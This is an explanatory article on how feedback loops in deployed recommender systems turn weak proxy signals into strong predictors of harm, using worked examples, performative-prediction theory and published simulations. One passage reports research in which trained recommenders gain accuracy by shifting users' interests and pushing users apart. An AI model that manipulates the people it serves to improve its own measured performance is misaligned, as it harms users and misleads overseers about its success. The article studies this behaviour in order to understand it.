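# Feedback loops in deployed recommender systems that strengthen weak proxy signals for harm

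## How a recommender system learns from responses it has itself caused

A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user of a platform sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond to them. Video apps, online shops, news sites and music services all depend on one. The predictions come from records of past behaviour, and much of that behaviour was itself a response to earlier recommendations. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that recommended content makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on modern platforms. The result is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape responses and those responses become data for later recommendations.

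The loop matters for safety because a platform can record that someone finished a video but usually has no record that the same person's mood sank over the following month. Finishing the video is a proxy signal, something the system can measure that stands in for something it cannot measure directly. The lasting low mood is a harmful outcome. A proxy signal may carry almost no information about a harmful outcome while engineers are developing the system, but track it closely after many rounds of recommending and retraining. Regulators have taken up a version of this problem. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of the app's recommendations. TikTok rejects the finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole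 effect'* (2026).

### One feed, step by step

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the feed of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends roughly 1.8 hours in the app. Each request for more videos triggers the same sequence of steps.

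The system first selects candidate items. The platform holds billions of videos, too many to score carefully, so a filter that uses less compute cuts them to several million. Such filters are typically simpler and less accurate versions of the ranking model, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). A video that the filter wrongly discards never reaches the ranking model, even if that model would have scored it highly.

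The system then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate video. To do this, it combines facts about the video, the context (place, season, time of day) and the user's embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises tastes inferred from past behaviour. TikTok says its feed predicts whether the user will like, share, comment on, finish or skip the video, mark it "Not Interested", or watch it for a certain time.

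Ranking combines these predictions into one weighted score per video. Suppose a feed uses only two predictions, finishing and liking. Clip A has a 60% chance of being finished and a 2% chance of being liked, while clip B has chances of 40% and 10%. If a like counts twice as much as a finish, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.64 to B's 0.60. If a like counts five times as much, B ranks higher, by 0.90 to 0.70, even though the user and the clips are the same. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, business goals determine the weights.

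The system sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. TikTok first swaps out top-ranked videos that are too similar to each other, for example because they share a sound. Exposure means what a user is shown, as opposed to what the user would choose from the whole catalogue. On a full-screen feed each video starts automatically, so even an immediate swipe is a response to something the system picked.

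The app logs the user's response. Watch time is the main signal because platforms can record it for nearly every impression (one showing of one video to one user), and because predicted watch time affects ranking and exposure, as *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) points out.

The last step is retraining, in which the new responses join the data the model learns from. General-purpose machine-learning software used to keep training and serving separate, and the model learned in batches. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) presents a system built at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, for online training, which lets a model learn from user feedback in real time. The platform that Luo and colleagues describe also updates its embeddings continuously. Recommendations influence later ones even when retraining is slow, but faster retraining shortens the delay.

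Users can't respond to a video that the feed never shows them. Luo and colleagues call the resulting feedback "self-censoring". A system that underestimates a user's interest in a category rarely shows it, so the system collects little evidence about that interest and may never correct its estimate.

### Why the system optimises a proxy

No platform can observe what a user wants, let alone what is good for that user. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper about YouTube Shorts, gives the example of three people who watch the same long video to the end. One scrolls on, one presses like and one presses dislike, but all three have the same watch time. Watch time also depends on the length of the video, and the obvious correction, using the fraction watched, tends to favour short videos. Likes, dislikes and survey answers are better evidence of preference,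 but few users supply them.

Better modelling can fix some of this. Chang and colleagues built a model that treats each recorded behaviour as a noisy measurement of a hidden "value" and separates out the part predictable from video length, the user's habits and the session alone. In live tests, the model raised YouTube Shorts' main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. But the hidden value concerns a single viewing, and they explicitly distinguish it from long-term user value. It can miss harm that builds up over many viewings, because a user may enjoy each of two hundred videos and still lose a night's sleep watching them.

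Harmful outcomes are usually missing from the logs because they tend to happen outside the app, days or weeks later, and may build up over thousands of impressions, no single one of which causes the harm. TikTok's published list of predicted responses, which the company describes as non-exhaustive, contains no measure of wellbeing. A model trained only on recorded responses cannot weigh unrecorded harm against watch time.

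*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a well-documented case of a proxy failing in medicine. A widely used algorithm for finding high-need patients used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs, and so favoured white patients over Black patients. Hospitals keep records of illness that someone can check the costs against, but a video app seldom has comparable records of its users' mood or sleep.

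### Association, reliance and causal effect

A signal's link to harm can "become stronger" in association, reliance or causal effect, and these are often confused. Association is how well the signal predicts the outcome in the logged data, whatever the cause. Reliance is how much the model's ranking depends on the signal. Causal effect is how much exposure itself changes the outcome.

In an invented example, an app has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are in a lasting low mood because of events unrelated to the app. Everyone sees 400 videos a day and finishes half of the ordinary ones. Users in a low mood finish 80% of melancholy videos, while other users finish 20%. No video ever changes anyone's mood in this example.

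At first, melancholy clips make up 2% of every feed. After retraining on the difference in finishing rates, the system raises their share to half of each low-mood user's feed and stops showing them to everyone else. Suppose also that the number of videos finished per day is normally distributed across users, with a standard deviation of 40.

| | Early feed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Melancholy clips a day, users in low mood | 8 | 200 |
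| Melancholy clips a day, other users | 8 | 0 |
| Average videos finished a day, users in low mood | 202 | 260 |
| Average videos finished a day, other users | 198 | 200 |
| Chance that a random low-mood user finishes more videos than a random other user | 53% | 86% |
| Users in low mood | 100 | 100 |

The number of videos a user finishes is at first little better than chance at identifying users in low mood, but it becomes a good indicator. Finishing videos has no causal effect on mood at any point, and the same 100 people are unhappy for the same reasons throughout.

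The system's reliance on predicted finishes may not have changed either, because the ranking formula can give them the same weight before and after. One way to measure reliance is to shuffle the finishing predictions and count how many videos change position in the feed. Reliance can also rise on its own, for example when a platform gives finishes more weight although nothing about its users has changed.

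Nobody can tell from the logs which of these has happened. In their survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) stress that behaviour data are observational rather than experimental. They explain that the system's choice of what to show affects which interactions appear in the data, and that this creates spurious associations alongside genuine ones. Isolating the causal effect would require showing melancholy clips to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing their moods afterwards with those of the other users. In the invented world, the two groups' moods would be the same.

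A rise in association is not evidence of harm by itself, but it can show where any harm would fall. Suppose each clip lowers mood very slightly. The early feed shows everyone eight clips a day, which might have a negligible effect. The later feed shows 25 times as many, all to people whose mood was already low. Total harm could then grow even if the effect of each clip stayed constant, because the loop had redirected exposure.

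### Five places where a loop can close

The term "feedback loop" covers several mechanisms. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by which part of an automated decision system the decision later alters. The last column of the table goes beyond the paper, which does not model a harmful outcome.

| Loop | Example in a video feed | Can it strengthen a weak proxy for harm? |
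|---|---|---|
| Sampling: alters who uses the system | Viewers who get nothing they like leave the app | Yes, or it can hide the harm, depending on who leaves |
| Individual: alters the person | Repeated dieting videos make a viewer more anxious about weight | Yes, and here the change in the person may itself be the injury |
| Feature: alters the measured record of the person | A viewing history fills up with whatever the feed offered | Yes, even if the person does not change |
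| Model: alters which data are available for retraining | The system gets no response to videos it did not show | Mostly it preserves an existing error |
| Outcome: alters the response before the system records it | A viewer finishes a clip because it was placed first | Yes, if the push works better on vulnerable users; it can also raise reliance |

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop for a toy recommender with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item. The system predicts each user's interest from past clicks, shows the item whenever the prediction exceeds one half, and then retrains.

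The most surprising result was that the feature loop reduced bias. The simulation began with one group's interest underestimated by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared because new clicks had replaced the faulty record. This helps a platform match people with videos, but it is more troubling when the hidden trait is a vulnerability. The melancholy example also involves a feature loop. People's moods stay fixed while their viewing records come to reflect those moods more sharply, so the records can become a better measure of who is unwell.

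Only the individual loop assumes that recommendations causally affect the user. In the simulation, each recommendation moved a user's interests towards the item and each omission moved them away, so interests polarised. This effect was an assumption of the model. Empirical work is needed to establish whether real feeds affect mood in a similar way, and how strongly.

In the sampling simulation, users left if they did not get the item, and newcomers tended to join whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. Departures on that scale could distort a proxy for harm in either direction. If contented users leave and compulsive viewers stay, heavy watching will become more closely associated with harm among the remaining users. The signal will look safer than it is if the users harmed by the feed quit, because the data will no longer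 include their harm.

With the model loop, only users who received the item contributed new training data. Predictions for the keener group soon became accurate, while those for the other group stayed poor for much longer. Luo and colleagues describe the same self-censoring, which on its own probably preserves a weak or mistaken estimate more than it strengthens one.

The outcome loop changed the clicks themselves. A recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20%, and the lack of one lowered it by the same amount. The model was retrained on these clicks, and its estimates of true interest ended up about 0.2 too high or too low. Pagan and colleagues note that a user could keep receiving videos because of past clicks, even with no interest in them. A ranker that can learn its own weights might come to rely more on clicks in this situation, because they keep matching its predictions even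 as they become a worse measure of what the user wants.

Real platforms can have several of these loops running at once. A reinforcing loop can also settle into a stable state instead of growing without limit. Pagan and colleagues' examples often did, though the stable state was sometimes badly skewed.

### Drift, and how the problem differs from popularity bias

Drift is any change over time in the data that a deployed model receives. Drift in inputs changes the mix of cases but not what each case implies. During school holidays, for instance, more teenagers use the app, but a given viewing history implies the same thing about its owner as before. Drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, often called concept drift, changes what the same input implies. In the melancholy example, about 12% of users who finish more than 240 videos a day are in low mood under the early feed, compared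 with about 33% after retraining. A safety threshold that engineers tuned on the early data would now correspond to a different risk of low mood.

Outside events such as a pandemic or a financial crisis can cause either kind of drift. In the invented example, the deployed model's own predictions cause it. This is called performative drift, and researchers study it as performative prediction. A platform can find drift in inputs by comparing this month's logs with last month's, but to detect the rise from 12% to 33%, it would need to know who was in low mood.

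Popularity bias is a better-known product of the same cycle and is easy to confuse with this one. Chen and colleagues define it as popular items being recommended more often than their popularity warrants. A small fraction of items attracts most interactions, the model scores those items too highly, and the extra exposure brings them still more interactions. De Pasquale and colleagues treat this as a problem for creators, since newcomers find it hard to gain attention, and distinguish it from the loops that act on users.

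Popularity bias can occur without harming anyone, as when a harmless hit song crowds out other harmless songs. A proxy can also become closely tied to harm without any item becoming a hit. In the example, melancholy clips rise from 2% to 5% of all views, so a platform-wide popularity chart would still list them as a minor category, even though they make up half the feed for one user in ten.

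## Formal models of how a weak link becomes strong

The melancholy-clip example compared a feed before and after retraining. The next example uses invented numbers to follow a loop update by update.

Ten per cent of an app's users belong to a group that will later report lasting low mood. They finish 60% of the sad videos they see, while other users finish 50%. Everyone finishes 50% of all other videos. All users watch the same amount, and sad videos make up 2% of every feed at the start. Each update multiplies a user's odds of being shown a sad video by their completion rate for sad videos divided by their completion rate for all other videos. This ratio is 1.2 for the group and 1 for other users, so other users' feeds never change.

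A 2% share means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Ten updates multiply the group's odds by 1.2^10, or about 6.2, which raises its share of sad videos to 11%.

| Updates | Sad videos in the group's feed | Sad videos in other feeds | Chance that a finished sad video came from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 11% | 2% | 42.8% |
| 20 | 44% | 2% | 74.5% |
| 30 | 83% | 2% | 84.7% |

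The last column compares the sad videos finished by the group with those finished by other users. After 20 updates, sad videos finished by the group make up 2.6% of everything the app shows (10% of users × 44% of their feed × 60% finished), while those finished by other users make up 0.9%. As with the melancholy clips, a weak signal became strong although no one's tastes changed and the videos harmed no one.

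Almost all of the change comes from exposure. After 20 updates, the group receives 71% of the sad videos that the app shows, so learning that a user also finished one raises the probability that they belong to the group by less than four percentage points. If the app showed sad videos to users at random, the group would account for only 11.8% of those finished.

The difference in taste mostly affects how long this takes. Sad videos fill half of the group's feed after about 21 updates with a completion rate of 60%, about 41 with 55%, and nearly 200 with 51%. A check for strong predictors of harm during development would probably miss a one-point difference, yet daily updates would turn it into a very large difference in exposure within seven months. Ordinary performance figures would hardly change. In the original example, the app's overall completion rate rises from 50.02% to 50.44% over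 20 updates.

The update rule is deliberately simple. It leaves out limits on repetition and competition from other interests, and it assumes that the system measures each user's completion rates exactly. If a user sees eight sad videos a day, a system using only that user's data would need nearly two weeks to clearly distinguish a ten-point gap in completion rates from chance. Real systems shorten this time by pooling data from similar users.

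### Changes in tastes, moods, supply and audience

Suppose now that watching sad videos makes people like them more, and that the group's completion rate rises by one percentage point with every update. Sad videos then fill about a fifth of the group's feed after 10 updates and 93% after 20. By then the group would finish 80% of the sad videos it saw. Even under random exposure, the signal would be more informative, with the group accounting for 15% of completed sad videos, up from 11.8%. That increase is small next to the effect of exposure, but it reflects a change in people's preferences as well as their feeds.

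In models of opinion, changes in a user's taste also affect engagement. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues of one user and a simple recommender. In that model, recommendations made the user's opinions more extreme, more extreme opinions raised engagement, and the loop sped up.

Exposure may also cause the harm. Let the group now consist of people who merely like sad videos, and suppose that each sad video watched per day adds 0.05 percentage points to a viewer's yearly risk of lasting low mood. For someone who watches 400 videos a day, the added risk is 0.4 points when 2% of them are sad and nearly nine points when 44% are. If low mood then leads people to finish more sad videos, users who started outside the group will join it. Removing sad videos would prevent cases of lasting low mood here,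 though it would have helped no one in the original example.

The supply of videos can also respond. After 20 updates in the original example, sad videos account for about 6% of all views, three times their initial share, and some creators will make more of them. Publishers reportedly adapted in this way when Facebook gave extra weight to comments and emotional reactions. If the new supply triples everyone's odds of being shown a sad video, the share of sad videos rises from 44% to 70% for the group and from 2% to nearly 6% for other users. The chance that a finished sad video was watched by someone in the group then falls from 74.5% to 62%, because so many other people are now watching them. Anyone who tracked only this association would conclude that the problem had eased, even though every user was seeing more sad videos.

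Users can also leave. In *Stay or Stray* (2026), majority and niche users arrive at a rate that depends on how well the recommendations suit them. Data from a commercial music service motivated the model; departures from the service correlated strongly with how well it matched users' preferences. If half of the users outside the group left the invented app after 20 updates, the chance that a finished sad video came from the group would rise from 74.5% to 85%, even though the feeds of those who stayed had not changed.

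There is little theory on how these routes combine. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) reviewed formal models of content recommendation and found that models of viewers and models of creators had developed largely separately.

### Interests that grow without limit

In the example with changing tastes, the growth was assumed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind paper, derives conditions under which interests become extreme. It represents a user's interest in an item, or in a category of items, as a number that can be positive or negative. The interest is "weakly degenerate" if, with probability 1, it eventually passes any limit, even if it then comes back. It is "strongly degenerate" if it moves away from its starting point without limit and stays away.

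Both theorems concern an item that the system shows infinitely often. Weak degeneracy requires a technical continuity condition and a threshold above which the user's interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest be bounded in size, and that the average change be upward by at least a fixed amount when interest is very high and downward by at least a fixed amount when it is very low. A user whose interest rises one step after every click and falls one step after every video left unclicked meets these conditions, because clicks outnumber non-clicks when interest is high.

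Jiang and colleagues call their conditions very mild. This is true for weak degeneracy, but it also makes that result less alarming than it sounds. An interest that falls halfway back to normal every day but receives random jolts of unlimited size also meets the conditions. It will eventually exceed any limit, perhaps once in a million years, but will spend nearly all its time close to normal. Strong degeneracy is the worrying result, and it depends on the assumption that high interest keeps rising on average. The theorem does not establish whether people's interest in sad or dieting videos rises this way.

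If repeated exposure drives a user's interest in an item to an extreme, the recommender system controls only how fast this happens, unless it stops showing the item. A perfectly accurate model that always shows the items of greatest interest generally produces the extreme fastest, while random recommendations produce it slowly. Jiang and colleagues found that a system can avoid showing any item infinitely often only if the pool of items grows at least in proportion to time. Even the constant uploads to video platforms may not prevent a harm such as low mood, because it probably depends on the category of video shown, and the uploads include new sad videos.

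Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) extended this model to erratic users in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*. They first added random noise to the user's interest at each step, with an average of zero and a fixed maximum size. The interest still grew without limit, however large that maximum was. Because the noise averages zero, it cancels out over time, while the effect of the clicks accumulates. In their simulations, more noise slowed the growth but did not stop it.

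Occasional resets did limit the loop. In this version, the user sometimes loses interest, for example through satisfaction or a competing interest, and the interest returns all or part of the way to a starting value. If *q* is the chance of a reset at each step and *s* is the fraction of the interest that remains afterwards, the bound on the expected interest is the average step size multiplied by (1/((1 − *s*)*q*) − 1). In the paper's set-up, the average step is 0.005 and interests start between −1 and 1. With a complete reset every 100 steps on average, the bound is about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of a click. With a complete reset every 1,000 steps, the bound is about 5, which corresponds to a 99% chance. A bounded loop can therefore still produce near-certain clicking if users seldom lose interest.

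The proofs for both noise and resets assume that the system eventually settles on one set of items and keeps showing them, which Khritankov and Pilkevich call the "constant best levers" condition. Their simulations gave similar results for selection rules that violated this condition. The resets also have to happen in the user, not just in the app's record of the user. In the worked example, clearing that record would return the feed to 2% sad videos, and the same climb would begin again.

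### Retraining towards a stable model

Beyond the effects on users described so far, a model's predictions can change the data it next learns from. Research on performative prediction studies how this affects the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework, which centers on the distribution map D(θ), the data that would result from deploying a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining finds the model with the lowest loss (average prediction error) on the data that the last model produced, then deploys it.

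A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when every model is measured on the data that model produces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) stress in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that neither property implies the other. Developers can check stability by retraining once, but to check optimality they would need to know how people would respond to every model they could have deployed.

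Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which translates easily into videos. Half of an app's users have a history of watching sad videos and half do not. Without any recommendations, the chance of finishing the next one is 50% plus μ for the first half and 50% minus μ for the second. The model learns a number θ and predicts 50% plus or minus θ. Its prediction also affects what happens, for instance through where the video appears, and widens the real gap by ε times θ on each side. Each retraining therefore sets the new θ to μ + ε × (old θ). The sequence settles at μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.4, this gives:

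| | θ | Finish rate, history of sad videos | Finish rate, no such history | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.05 | 55% | 45% | 0.2475 |
| Stable model | 0.083 | 58.3% | 41.7% | 0.2431 |
| Optimal model | 0.25 | 65% | 35% | 0.2375 |

Retraining widens the gap from 10 points to nearly 17. The optimal model would produce a gap of 30. It predicts finish rates of 75% and 25%, which exaggerate the real difference, but the exaggeration pushes the two halves of the audience apart and makes their behaviour easier to predict. The model is optimal only in the sense that it minimises prediction error, so if the predicted outcome were an injury, the optimal model could be one that made injuries more predictable by causing more of them.

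Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges on a single stable model if three conditions hold:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least an amount γ in every direction, so each dataset has one clear best model.
- The loss is smooth, which means that its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change.
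- The data respond to the model only so much. Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to move probability to turn the old distribution into the new one, and ε is less than γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the initial distance. Under related assumptions, the stable model is also within a distance proportional to ε of the optimal one.

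If any condition is dropped, retraining can fail to converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in the outcome are common wherever someone acts on a prediction only once it crosses a threshold. A feed that sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos has such a threshold, since a tiny change in score can decide whether a user sees a video. The convergence theorem therefore may not hold for a ranked feed.

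The 2020 paper also covers only weak feedback. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) deals with strong feedback, using watch time as an example. Suppose a platform displays videos with higher predicted watch time more prominently, so that actual watch time equals *a* times a video's quality plus *b* times its predicted watch time. Repeated retraining multiplies the contribution of quality by 1/(1 − *b*), which is 2 when *b* is 0.5 and 10 when *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the predictions generally grow without limit.

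Developers can prevent this in two ways. They can add a penalty for large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation, and a large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. They can also rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proved that the rescaled predictions eventually rank videos by quality for any positive *b*, although this takes longer when *b* is large compared with *a*. For example, even if clicks were 90% due to the display and 10% due to the video's quality, retraining with rescaling would eventually rank by quality.

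This is good news for a platform concerned about its model drifting into nonsense, but it is less reassuring about harm, because "quality" in the proof means whatever part of watch time does not depend on the model. That can include a vulnerable person's tendency to keep watching. In the worked example, the loop amplifies the lasting signal, which is the ten-point difference in how often the group finishes sad videos.

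The ranking result also assumes that feedback is equally strong for every video. Hardt's more general formula lets *b* vary between videos, so each prediction is amplified by its own factor. If two videos have the same underlying appeal, but prominence has a moderate effect on viewing for one (*b* = 0.5) and a strong effect for the other (*b* = 0.9), the second video's prediction will be five times as high. Content that people watch mainly because it is prominent could therefore rise to the top.

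Developers can estimate *b* from three successive models. If retraining changes the predictions by 8 units and then by 4, with no penalty in use, *b* is 0.5. The method fails if quality or the strength of feedback changes over time, as both probably do on a live platform.

### When accuracy improves because the users changed

In the coin example, the optimal model gained accuracy by making people more predictable. Ordinary retraining did not reach that model because each round treated the data as fixed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning algorithm will find such gains. In the paper, an incentive exists whenever some behaviour would improve measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training.

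Researchers used very small tests to find out which algorithms keep hidden a model's incentive to make its later predictions easier. In one test, a model predicts two random quantities that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so the model can accept a larger error now to get an easier task later. Models trained in the ordinary way did not do this.

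Large populations of models often failed the test once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. No individual model was trained to look ahead, but models that had made their own surroundings easier to predict scored better and so were copied more often. In a second test, even without this selection, a simple trial-and-error learner set to value only its immediate reward failed in three of five runs because its past and present actions were correlated.

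Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article raised interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate. A proposed remedy, which rotates models between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own influence, largely worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

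That simulation assumed that users could be changed, so it is not evidence that real feeds change them. It does show that a change in training method can increase the effect while the stated objective stays the same. Companies can create a similar outer layer of selection by testing several rankers, keeping the one that holds users' attention best over a month and repeating the process, even if each ranker is trained only to predict the next response.

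### How independent data can limit the bias

Loops of this kind stay within bounds if enough of the training data comes from outside the loop. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a simple version of this result. Before each new model is trained, the training set gains *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. Suppose the rate at which the model gives some label, such as "nurse", differs from the rate in its training data by at most δ on average. The total bias then never exceeds δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*. If the model labels half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and if it labels 80%, the limit is 5δ.

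Whether δ is small depends a good deal on how the model turns probabilities into answers. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, two thirds of the women pictured in a healthcare dataset are nurses and the rest are doctors, but the pictures don't show which are which. A model that always gives the likeliest answer labels every new picture "nurse". If the new pictures double the dataset, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that randomly answers "nurse" two thirds of the time makes more mistakes but leaves the share at 67%.

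The experiments covered both situations. When a general image classifier labelled 80% of new data, the share of pictures labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points over the whole run. The other experiment used a model that labels activities in photographs, and focused on activities where 70% of the people pictured were women. The initial model already labelled 90% of these people as women, so δ was large, and 16 rounds of feedback raised the figure to 97%.

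A feed that always shows the highest-scoring videos resembles the model that always answers "nurse". A feed that sampled videos in proportion to their predicted appeal would be closer to the stable case, but with lower predicted engagement. The theorem does not carry over directly to recommender systems, however, because Taori and Hashimoto assume that the model affects only the labels, not which pictures people take, whereas a recommender determines which videos users can respond to. If the formula were applied to the worked example, *m* would be zero because every response follows a recommendation, and there would be no limit. On a real platform, the nearest equivalent of independent data is searches, direct visits and randomly chosen recommendations.

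Hardt's later analysis of language models trained partly on their own output suggests that how long old data are kept also matters. Suppose 20% of each new batch is independent of the models' output. If each model learns only from the latest batch, the initial error halves in about three rounds. If all earlier data stay in the training set, the total number of rounds must eventually grow about 32-fold for each further halving.

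### Loops that damp themselves, and stable models that still do harm

Some loops weaken the signal that started them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts self-fulfilling predictions with self-negating ones. If a hospital predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted and arranges extra care, that care may prevent the readmission. A feed could work similarly if a prediction of distress led it to show fewer sad videos. It would need a model that predicts distress and a rule that acts against the prediction, whereas a model of completion rates normally reinforces its predictions.

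Boredom is a more ordinary source of damping. Jiang and colleagues analysed a simple case in which interest changes at each step by *k* times its current level, plus a constant. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed level however often the system shows the item. If *k* is positive, interest grows exponentially, and if *k* is below −2, it swings ever more widely. Dean and colleagues give an example of fading memory in which a viewer's attention span halves at each step and good videos replenish it. If video quality is constant, attention span settles at twice the amount that each video restores.

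A loop can damp itself completely and still strengthen the link to harm. Suppose that the group in the worked example, people prone to low mood, tires of sad videos, so that its completion rate falls from 60% to 50% by the time these videos fill a fifth of its feed. The ratio of completion rates is then 1, and the model is stable because the updates stop changing anything. But the group now sees ten times as many sad videos as everyone else, and it accounts for 53% of finished sad videos, up from 11.8% at the start.

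A model is stable when retraining no longer changes it. This definition does not account for harm, and a feed can be stable because it has finished sorting people. Prediction error is no better as a warning. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) defines a reinforcing loop by errors that shrink towards zero as the data come to match the predictions. An engineer would normally take shrinking errors after launch as a sign of success.

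The theory of stable models has another gap that matters for harms that build up slowly. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic framework has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. A user who has watched sad videos for a year would respond just like a newcomer. A review also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes extensions to settings that change over time, in which retraining still converges under suitable conditions. But convergence again means that the model stops changing, and a person's mood might keep getting worse after that.

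To make a recommender account for harm, someone has to put harm into its objective. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Meta and two universities, does this for a system whose recommendations affect how inclined users are to consume harmful content. The paper identifies conditions under which users' interests settle, then looks for the recommendations that best balance clicks against harm after that point. In a partly synthetic test with movie data, these policies did better than the baselines on clicks and harm together. A platform could use such a policy only if it knew which content was harmful, and in the worked example nothing marks sad videos as a concern until people report their moods.

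## What simulations of repeated retraining have found

The worked examples so far followed one category of video and one simple update rule. In a simulation, hundreds or thousands of artificial users can respond to a working recommender system, which retrains on their responses. Real records of what people watched or bought can supply the starting point. Simulations can't establish how people respond to recommendations, because the researchers have to write the rules for how the artificial users respond. Much of the variation in published results comes from differences in those rules.

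### Users who become more alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user chose one item based on its appeal and its position in the recommended list. For a user to choose the tenth item over the first, it had to appeal to them about six times as much. Users knew nearly all of an item's value to them before choosing, so their poor choices came mostly from the ranking.

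In one version of the simulation, the recommender trained once after 50 steps and then ran for another 50. In the other, it first trained after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. On average across ten simulated worlds, the feedback loop made users' choices overlap more without making users better off, and the overlap grew with more retraining cycles. Users whose choices had converged most tended to get less value.

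In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users accepted recommended films with a probability that fell exponentially down the list. The simulation then added the accepted films to the users' profiles and retrained the system. The average popularity of recommended films rose under all three algorithms tested.

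Women made up 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings. The mix of genres in their profiles moved further from its starting point than men's did, and the difference between the two groups' profiles shrank sharply. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The change was also partly built into the simulation, because acceptance depended only on rank, so a simulated woman accepted the top film just as readily when it didn't suit her.

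This convergence works against the mechanism in the melancholy example, which made vulnerable users' records more distinctive. If everyone's history fills up with the same popular items, it becomes harder to tell from a viewing history who is vulnerable. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how finely the system personalises.

Chance can also affect the results. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2022) describes a simulation in which 4,000 artificial users each received one of 200 items per step. Each user had a fixed probability of choosing each item. The system began with responses to only 0.1% of the possible user-item pairs and retrained after every step until each user had seen every item.

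Burghardt and Lerman ran each setting up to ten times and compared the popularity of items at the halfway point. When the system always recommended the item with the highest predicted appeal, the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. Including some random recommendations made the runs more consistent and brought popularity closer to what users would have chosen after seeing everything. It also cut prediction error to nearly the level achieved with purely random recommendations. Users chose more items overall, because the improvement in the model's recommendations outweighed the loss from the random ones.

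A live platform runs only once, so if one kind of video has become closely tied to low mood there, a slightly different start might have tied another kind to it instead. Burghardt and Lerman acknowledge that recommending items at random has its own risk, because some of the items could be harmful.

### False alarms that become deaths

Hospitals record deaths, so researchers can simulate a loop in which a prediction helps to cause the harm it predicts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with 31,269 intensive care records, in which about 10% of patients died. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctors believe it, they may offer palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The death then enters the training data as a correct prediction. A wrong prediction of survival has no such effect,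 because a patient who would have died despite treatment still dies.

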